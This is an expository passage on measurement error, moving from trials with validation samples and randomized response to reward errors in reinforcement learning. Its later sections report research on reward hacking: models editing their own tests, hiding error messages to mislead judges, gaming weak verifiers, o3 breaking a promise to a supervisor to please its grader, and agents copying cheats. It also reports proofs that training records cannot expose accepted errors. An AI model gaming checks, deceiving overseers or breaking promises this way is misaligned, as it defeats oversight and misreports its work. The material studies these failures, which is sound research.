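A sample of 20 was enough to make the bias small when R² was 0.8, but a sample of 50 was needed when R² was 0.5. When R² was 0.2, none of the sample sizes that Nab and colleagues tried was large enough. In a small and noisy sample, the estimated slope can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large corrected effect. If the estimated slope is negative, the corrected effect can have the wrong sign. Nab and colleagues say in their discussion that samples as small as 15 can improve a trial, but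 in their simulations this holds for errors that are the same in both arms. Correcting treatment-dependent error requires a larger sample because the evaluator has to estimate two lines.

Even validation samples that make the bias small leave a lot of noise in the estimate. A validation sample in which some women took iron and others did not is also a small trial, so the evaluator could ignore the readings and compare the true levels in that sample. The table shows roughly how far each approach would typically be from the true effect of 6.9 grams per litre. The figures come from standard formulas and the settings of Nab and colleagues' simulation, and they assume that the women in the validation sample were also randomly assigned.

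| Approach | R² of 0.8, 20 women validated | R² of 0.5, 50 women validated |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected readings from the trial | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Corrected readings | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| True levels in the validation sample alone | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Weighted average of the last two | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Correction is much better than relying on 20 women when the readings are accurate, but when they are noisy it does slightly worse than using only the 50 women with trusted measurements and ignoring the 400 in the trial. A weighted average of the two estimates is best in both cases, and Deutschmann and Tjernström recommend it. But an error of 2.7 is still large next to an effect of 6.9. An evaluator who can afford only a few dozen trusted measurements should expect to learn whether the recorded effect is badly wrong, but not to get a precise replacement for it.

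### Validation samples from somewhere else

It is tempting to save money by borrowing a validation sample from an earlier study. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* examines when this works. The study derives a short formula for the case in which the error depends on some characteristic of the people, such as their age:

bias in the borrowed mean error = effect of the characteristic on the error × difference in its average between the two samples

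Bias arises only if both parts are non-zero. For example, if men and women misreport equally, it does not matter that one sample has more men.

The study tried to correct PREMIER with data from OPEN, a separate study of 484 people that compared diet reports with urine samples. Men made up 54 per cent of OPEN but 38 per cent of PREMIER. If men understate their sodium by 0.4 and women by 0.2, the average understatement is 0.308 in OPEN and 0.276 in PREMIER, so OPEN's figure is 0.032 too large for PREMIER.

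To fix this, the evaluator can give more weight to the people in the validation sample who resemble those in the trial. Here each man in OPEN would count for 0.70 (38 ÷ 54) and each woman for 1.35 (62 ÷ 46), which gives the correct 0.276. With many characteristics, the evaluator estimates the odds that a person with a given set of them is in the trial rather than the validation sample, and uses those odds as the weight.

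In simulations, weighting removed nearly all of the bias when the model behind the weights was right, and usually much of it when the model was too simple. The results for real people were mixed. These are the mean errors for people in standard care:

| | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mean error in PREMIER | −0.227 | −0.305 |
| Estimate from OPEN, unweighted | −0.228 | −0.228 |
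| Estimate from OPEN, weighted | −0.326 | −0.321 |

Weighting cut the error at 18 months by about 80 per cent, but at 6 months it worsened an estimate that had been almost exact. The study emphasises the 18-month result, though the original trial's main results were for 6 months. PREMIER participants understated their sodium intake by more as time went on, even under standard care, so an external sample that gives almost the same answer for both dates cannot be right about both. The unweighted estimate at 6 months may have been accurate by luck. The two studies also had very different participants (6 per cent were black in OPEN and 34 per cent in PREMIER, and average body mass index was 28 and 33), so this was a hard test for weighting.

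More fundamentally, no weighting of the OPEN sample could show how PREMIER's programmes changed people's reports, because nobody in OPEN had been through those programmes. Most outside validation samples have the same limitation, because researchers collect them under ordinary conditions. A sample taken from the trial's own participants before the programme starts also has this limitation.

The evaluator then knows the error in one arm and has to assume a range for the other. Suppose a programme appears to cut sodium by 0.30, and the mean error under standard care is −0.30. If the evaluator thinks the mean error under treatment is between −0.50 and −0.20, the true reduction is between 0.10 and 0.40. Without a validation sample, the evaluator would have to guess both errors, but the one still unknown here, the error under treatment, is the one that makes the problem hard.

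It is much better to validate the reports of a random sample of people from both arms after the programme has had time to affect their answers, as the survey of parents did in the trial of gun safety advice. Preferably, researchers should choose the sample after people have reported, because someone who expects a urine test may answer more carefully than others. Researchers also have to follow up people who refuse validation, because they may be the most likely to have misreported.

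### Asking in a different way

Some outcomes, such as whether a girl has experienced violence, have no trusted measurement to validate self-reports against. Researchers then have to make truthful answers easier to give. Rosenman and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the reason for misreporting. If girls are unsure what counts as violence, the survey can ask about specific acts in words that girls use themselves. This should also make a girl's answers depend less on whether the programme taught her a definition.

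If girls fear the consequences of telling, researchers can use randomized response, a method that hides each person's answer but reveals the average. In one version, each girl secretly rolls a die. She answers yes if it shows 1, no if it shows 6 and truthfully otherwise. A yes therefore proves nothing about her. If 15 per cent of girls have experienced violence, the share answering yes will be

1/6 + (4/6 × 15%) = 26.7%

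The researchers know how the die works, so they can subtract the 1/6 and divide by 4/6 to recover the 15 per cent. The three-card method, which Rosenman and colleagues also mention, protects people by grouping the sensitive answer with harmless ones.

The die adds noise, so in this example the researchers would need about three and a half times as many girls for the same precision. The method also works only if girls trust it and follow the rules. If the programme makes them more trusting, some of the difference in error between the arms will remain. Still, hiding individual answers makes girls in both arms less afraid to tell, so the programme can't change that fear as much.

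### Outcomes that machines read

Recording outcomes by computer removes errors caused by forgetfulness and embarrassment, but a treatment can still change how the readings relate to the true outcome. In the satellite study of crop burning in India, a farmer who ploughed early could hide the charring that the images were supposed to detect.

Studies of software development have a similar problem. Researchers can easily count lines of code or the changes programmers submit, and Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI raised such counts by 14 to 51 per cent. But AI may write longer code that does the same job, or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI produced 47 per cent more lines per hour of expected work, even though their tasks took longer. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, as developers disagreed about whether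 AI had led them to do more than the task required. But an evaluator who had only the line counts would have recorded a large productivity gain, while the logged times showed a loss.

Language models that mark written work could produce the same kind of error. Suppose a school authority tests an AI writing tutor and uses a language model to mark the essays. Before the trial, the model's marks agreed well with teachers' marks. If the tutor encourages a style that the model marks higher than teachers would, that agreement will not hold for the treated pupils' essays.

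The authority can check by having teachers mark 100 randomly chosen essays from each arm without knowing which pupils had the tutor. Suppose the language model's marks are 6 points higher with the tutor than without it, but the teachers' sample shows that its marks are 1 point too high for untreated pupils and 4 points too high for treated ones. The difference between these errors is 3 points, so the tutor improved the essays by about 3 points rather than 6. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling error in that difference alone would leave a range of about 1.6 to 4.4 points for the true gain. This range is narrow enough to show that the tutor helped and that the model's marks overstated the gain.

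## How reinforcement learning moves a policy toward the errors in its reward

In the imaginary trial of a writing tutor, a language model marked the essays but did not affect what pupils wrote. In reinforcement learning, the marks also determine how training changes the model that produced the outputs, so outputs that are marked too highly tend to become more common.

The bias identity still applies, with training as the treatment and the reward as the recorded outcome:

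change in average reward = change in average true outcome + change in average error

Suppose that a model writes programs, that the true outcome is whether a program is correct, and that the verifier accepts every correct program. The only mistakes are then accepted errors, which are wrong programs that the verifier rewards. Training might have these results:

| Out of 100 programs | Before training | After training |
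|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 25 |
| Wrong but accepted | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong and rejected | 65 | 15 |
| Average reward | 35% | 85% |
| Share of rewarded programs that are wrong | 14% | 71% |

The reward rises by 50 points because accepted errors rise by 55 points while correctness falls by 5. A developer who watched only the reward would think training had gone very well.

The developer can have the model attempt the same tasks before and after training, so this comparison doesn't require a lottery. But the bias remains even in this ideal comparison.

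### A fixed verifier with a changing error rate

The verifier in this example gives any given program the same result before and after training. But it accepts 5 of the 70 wrong programs before training (7 per cent) and 60 of the 75 wrong programs after it (80 per cent), so its error is differential.

The error rate rises because training changes which wrong programs the model writes. Before training, its faulty programs might crash in many different ways, and the tests catch most of them. After training, most of its faulty programs handle the inputs that the tests cover and fail on others. This resembles coaching and the Nairobi example, in which the programme changed which girls had something to report.

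A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, the share of wrong outputs that a verifier rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model it checked became stronger.

Random errors are much less dangerous. If a verifier accepts a random 7 per cent of wrong programs, the model cannot learn to write the kind that gets through. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors mostly slow learning down if the verifier is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one, which is the same condition Jiang and Ding found for trials with yes-or-no outcomes. When that condition fails, more training achieves nothing or makes the model worse.

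Experiments mostly support this. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and a model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 per cent when the rewards were clean. Another model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, so the condition does not predict every result. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the trained model got less than 1 per cent of answers right, compared with 86 per cent under a clean reward.

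### When the policy changes the measurement

A trained policy can also interfere with the measuring process, which is closer to falsification. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three ways to do this: "wireheading" is rewriting the code that computes the reward, "feedback tampering" is influencing the people whose ratings train a reward model, and "input tampering" is manipulating the information the reward function receives. For example, a model that can edit files might replace a failing test with one that always passes, and the same faulty program would then earn a reward it would not have earned before.

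*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers a case that is harder to classify, in which human judges see only part of what a model did. In one example, a model installing software can add a command that hides error messages. The judges do not change their standards, but they may prefer a failed installation with no visible errors to an honest attempt that shows some. The paper calls this "deceptive inflation". A policy shows it, relative to another policy, if it makes judges overestimate its performance more and also looks better to them overall. The difference in overestimation is one part of the error gap.

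Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the line between tampering with a reward and exploiting a bad one is imprecise. If we count the state of the test file as part of the model's output, an edited test file is another output that a fixed rule rewards by mistake. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. Locking the test file stops the model from editing it but does nothing about programs that pass weak tests, much as guarding the answer sheets does nothing about coaching.

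### Corrupted rewards and hackable rewards

The theory behind this is older than the current methods for training language models. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) assign a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ, to every situation an AI agent can be in. In one of their examples, a real agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. In another, an imaginary household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

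They prove that an agent cannot reliably do well without some limit on how rewards can be corrupted. The proof resembles the argument about World A and World B. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent behaves identically in both, so if it earns an average true reward of 0.9 in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. Similarly, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

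Limiting the number of corrupt situations does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider a cautious agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. With ten suspect situations, of which at most two are corrupt, this agent can still settle permanently in one where it loses 0.9 of a possible reward of 1 at every step.

Their remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation from somewhere else. A supervisor outside the bathroom can report that standing in the shower is worthless, even if the sensor in the shower cannot. The agent can learn a situation's true reward if it can observe the situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt, because the majority must then be right. An audit test in a school relies on the same principle.

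Skalse and colleagues later asked when a proxy reward (an imperfect stand-in for the true one) is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2).

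A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but not if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on this proxy and a true reward of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so switching to this policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that once we allow every random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

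Almost every practical verifier is therefore hackable, so the definition is of little use for telling good verifiers from bad ones. It also can't be used to predict whether training will ever find the harmful switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to a comparison of treated and untreated groups. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

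Reward hacking is a narrower concept than differential error. If correct programs had risen from 30 to 32 per cent and wrongly accepted programs from 5 to 53 per cent, the reward would have reached 85 per cent. This would not be reward hacking, because the model would have improved, but 48 of the 50 percentage points gained would come from wrongly accepted programs.

### When correctness falls as reward rises

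In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, called the verifier, supplies the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training produces reward hacking. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output, and treat training as a smooth process that always moves in the direction that raises average reward fastest.

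Let *p* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the example with 100 programs, *p* goes from 0.35 to 0.85 and *q* from 0.14 to 0.71. The share of outputs that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*), and it changes at the rate

(1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t* − *p* · d*q*/d*t*

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted outputs are wrong. Reward hacking occurs if, at any point in training,

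*p* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t*

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, so 30 per cent of outputs are correct. A small training step raises *p* by 0.2 percentage points and *q* by 0.3. The rise in acceptance adds 0.12 points to the share of correct outputs, and the rise in the wrong share subtracts 0.15, so correctness falls by 0.03 points. If *q* had risen by only 0.2 points, correctness would have improved slightly even though a larger share of the rewarded outputs was wrong.

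The remaining question is what makes *q* grow. For each type of output, there is a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) that makes that type more common as fast as possible. Call these directions *C* for correct outputs, *E* for accepted errors and *N* for rejected outputs. Then *q* grows exactly when

(*E* − *C*) · (*C* − *N*) + *q*‖*E* − *C*‖² > 0

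Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Accepted errors are rewarded too, so training moves the model towards them in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. This term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions are held fixed, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves.

They call the first term leakage. It is positive if the adjustments that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. For instance, if most rejected programs crash, learning not to crash might help the model write shallow programs even more than it helps the model write correct ones. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the same adjustments favour correct outputs over accepted errors.

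Moya and colleagues tested this in an artificial problem small enough that they could calculate every quantity exactly. At the start of training, the verifier accepted two-thirds of outputs. The table shows the two terms at that point, calculated with their formulas, and what then happened to correctness.

| Accepted outputs wrong at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
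|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |

The middle row is the most worrying for a developer, because an audit early in training would have found that correctness was improving. Moya and colleagues also kept the starting share at 30 per cent and changed only the rejected outputs. Correctness fell early in training in one version and did not fall at all in another. A developer therefore cannot predict reward hacking from the verifier's initial error rate alone.

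In the example with 100 programs, only 14 per cent of accepted outputs are wrong at the start, so hack bias would be fairly weak, and the errors would probably become more common only if leakage also contributed. Leakage could contribute if one trick passes the tests on many tasks, while each correct program needs different work.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, spot accepted errors in the data that training already produces, even if they keep every prompt, output, reward and parameter update.

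If two training runs differ only in whether all the outputs the verifier accepts are correct, they produce identical records. Both start from the same model and use the same random choices, so at the first step the model gets the same prompt and writes the same output, the verifier gives the same reward, and the training procedure makes the same update. The same holds at every later step. An alarm based on these records will therefore go off just as often when every accepted output is correct as when some are wrong.

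A monitor may know that some accepted outputs are wrong without being able to tell which ones. For any way of labelling the accepted outputs as correct or wrong, the opposite labelling fits the record equally well, so any conclusion about whether a particular output is correct is wrong under one of the two. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without reducing correct outputs, because under the opposite labelling the same update reduces correct outputs without reducing errors.

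Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without this penalty the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If the divergence from the starting policy (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is 0.02, the rate of accepted errors could have risen or fallen by up to 10 percentage points.

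The proofs concern guarantees that hold no matter which accepted outputs are wrong. As Moya and colleagues note, the proofs do not imply that every monitor fails in practice. A programmer who reads the outputs and knows what the task requires can rule out many of the possible labellings of outputs as right or wrong. But the programmer is then a second source of information about correctness, and also makes errors.

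### Correcting training with audited outputs

An audit in this setting reveals whether an accepted output is really correct. The simplest correction is to adjust the model at each step so that the errors found by audits become less likely. This can also make correct outputs less likely, because they depend on the same parameters.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove from the correction any part that would change the acceptance rate. Suppose the next training step would raise the acceptance rate by 1 point, all of it from accepted errors. If the correction lowers accepted errors by 3 points without changing the acceptance rate, it must raise correct outputs by 3 points. The combined step then lowers accepted errors by 2 points and raises correct outputs by 3.

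Their guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model produces and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors. Auditing a random quarter of accepted outputs also works on average if each error found counts four times, although the estimates are noisier. Like a validation sample from the treated arm of a trial, these audits measure the error under treatment. They must continue throughout training because the model's errors keep changing.

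To test this in practice, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table of rules. A correct answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and at least one of the others wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed the model examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The results are percentages of outputs on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

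| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary training | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Simple correction, all accepted outputs audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Full correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Full correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Ordinary training produced a recorded gain of about 30 points but a true loss of about 28, an error gap of about 58 points. Training with audits reached almost the same reward with nearly all answers correct, so no one could have told from the reward alone which model had learned the task.

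The full correction worked faster than the simple one but ended up no better. After five rounds of training, 85 per cent of answers were correct with the full correction and 66 per cent with the simple one. Both worked with complete audits, as expected, because subtracting all the accepted errors from the reward leaves only correctness. More usefully, about 72 audits per run did nearly as well as 293.

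The experiment's conditions favoured both the problem and the remedy. The researchers had planted the flaw and taught the model to exploit it, and more than half of the model's accepted outputs were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify an existing habit very quickly, but not how often models develop such habits without being taught. The audits also contained no mistakes, whereas audits of real programs or essays would contain some.

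### Reward errors that do no harm

An error in the reward does not always make the trained policy worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. Some errors are benign. If the model almost never produces an output, the reward for that output hardly matters. If an output's reward is wrong but still below the model's current average, the output will usually not become more common.

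Other errors are helpful. In the simplest version of their model, training favours an output at a rate equal to

probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The rate is about 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so training initially favours the mediocre output about 17 times as strongly. The model can become so likely to produce the mediocre output that it rarely tries anything else, and learning stalls. If the verifier wrongly gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, training would move straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

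They found a similar effect when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half credit for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one with half credit, while with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, half credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The theorem covers only a simplified model with a single prompt.

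These results are consistent with those of Moya and colleagues, who assume that the verifier never rejects a good output. They also show that an evaluator and a developer want different things from a measure. Any error gap makes the evaluator's estimate wrong, but a developer may accept a misleading reward if it produces a better model, just as a school might accept a bonus that inflates test scores if it also improves teaching. The developer still needs a separate measure to find out whether the model is better.

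### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

An evaluator usually estimates an effect once, and a mistake in the estimate does not change what the pupils in the trial know. Reinforcement learning uses the reward at every update, so an error in the reward at one update affects which outputs the model produces next. People also learn to exploit a measure, as pupils seem to have done in the Mexican trial, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a training run can make hundreds of updates before anyone checks an output by hand.

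Repeated optimisation does not always increase the error, though. Zhang (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) trained two versions of the same small model on 250 short programming tasks. One was rewarded when its programs passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other was rewarded using about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the accepted programs that Zhang examined as apparent errors were actually wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, as judged by the extra tests.

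Accepted errors were about as common at the start of training as at the end, so they largely cancel out when a developer compares the model before and after training. One possible reason they did not spread is that the wrong programs had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 were different, so the model may have had no single trick to learn. Zhang found similar results with two other small models and warns that larger models or longer training could give different results.

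The comparison with cheating can also mislead people about motives. A teacher who corrects students' answer sheets knows what the answers were meant to show, but a trained policy may edit its own tests simply because outputs that did so earned more reward earlier in training. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related point that competence often precedes comprehension. Trials can also be biased without dishonest participants, as the Kenyan farmers' reports of their land showed. A developer who finds no sign of deception in a model's reasoning therefore still has to check whether its rewarded outputs are correct.

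## Experiments that measure a trained model against a second standard

Researchers can check whether a model has learned its task by training it on one measure and scoring its outputs on a second measure not used in training. They usually compare the two scores at several points in the training run. The model is probably getting better at the task if both scores rise, but if only the training score rises, errors that the training measure counts as correct are probably becoming more common.

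The design resembles an audit test in schools, but researchers can score the same outputs on both measures. A gap between the scores therefore can't come from differences in who took each test or how hard they tried, as it can in schools. Researchers can also train a second copy of the model on a better reward and see whether the gap still appears.

### Proxy and reference scores

Early experiments used one reward model to check another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the reference in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive. The reference model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both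 the proxy and the reference model. The proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and later fell.

The simplest way to optimise is to generate many answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that the reference score of the chosen answer follows

reference score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, which grows with the number of answers to choose from, and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the average answer scores 0. The answer that the proxy rates highest then has a reference score of 0.83 when chosen from 10 answers and 1.00 when chosen from 150, but only 0.66 when chosen from 60,000. A larger pool is more likely to contain answers that the proxy badly overrates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training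 data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets. The decline was less severe with larger proxies and more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger reference model with 70 billion parameters and fitted a new formula that explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

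### Human judges and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at spotting its errors. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The reward for answers to the questions came from a model of human judgments. The reward for programs depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people check code. The true outcome came from an answer key for the questions and from a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, for the programs. Paid judges then had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

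| Task and training reward | Rise in approval of all outputs (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed on either task. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

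These judges had not supplied the training reward, so their approval was a second measure. A developer who used them to audit the training would have concluded that the model had improved. After training, some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge had written, although the model had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key and the full set of tests instead, accuracy rose and the judges' approval of wrong outputs increased much less.

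### A reward model that had not read the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for this experiment and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the set-up was unrealistic. The code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the text.

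They reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model. The training reward and true accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference.

This undermines the question-answering result as evidence about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to give the reward model the text. But the judges in the original study did approve more wrong answers after training, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part with people. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the study's code cut short about a third of the problems. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often cannot read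 everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention the cuts. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model is more likely to learn to persuade when correct answers earn it little extra reward.

### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) checks the same output on the same problem twice, which avoids the common objection that audit tests cover different content. Each problem describes some trains and lists which of them go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The weaker check tests only whether the output gives every train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west"). The stricter check renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other features, so a list of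 names fails while a real rule still works.

The table shows results for three OpenAI models on the 250 hardest problems. The last column, the sum of the first two, is the score each model would have got on the weaker check alone.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed only by listing | Would pass the weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
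| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The weaker check would have ranked the three models in exactly the wrong order. Some lists were also disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1."

Helff and colleagues found no listing in models they believed had been developed without verifiable rewards. That comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trained its models and the models differ in many other ways. Two open models trained on verifiable rewards, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also produced no lists, but a later version of the 32B model with more of this training produced 13 in 1,000 problems.

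A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the check that supplied the reward. When the weaker check supplied it, the scores on both checks rose until about step 250. After that, the weaker check's score kept rising while the stricter check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. When the stricter check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

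The model stopped improving at the intended task while the reward kept rising steadily, and an audit at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. This was not reward hacking in the strict sense.

### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

Two models can give identical outputs for different reasons. For example, if the grader rewards honest answers, a model that follows its developers' wishes and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will both answer honestly, so a second score on the same outputs cannot distinguish the two.

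Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. The documents had to give the grader and the leaders opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that had learned one authority's preference sometimes inferred that the others shared it.

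The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
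|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

They found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, company leaders or European law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the model had simply absorbed the documents better by the later stages. On two of the four main tests, however, the increase was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed.

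The method also gave larger readings for models already known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to edit their own tests. In one, swapping the documents changed the coding style by 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, the figure rose from 2 to 15 percentage points.

A model like the late version of o3 could do well on an honesty test because its training had linked such tests with rewards for honesty. A good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But all the evidence of growth over time comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get the method working, so if they found no effect in a new model, they could not be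 sure that none existed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, Vaid (2026) found that agents can pick up cheating from one another (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. A program and AI reviewers then inspected the code for cheating, which provided a second standard besides the tests.

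Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The models were not trained further, so these agents were responding to what they had read.

Showing agents a rejected cheat could still lead them to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. One explanation is that other agents can learn a working method even from a rejected cheat. The promise of acceptance also mattered without an example. When agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

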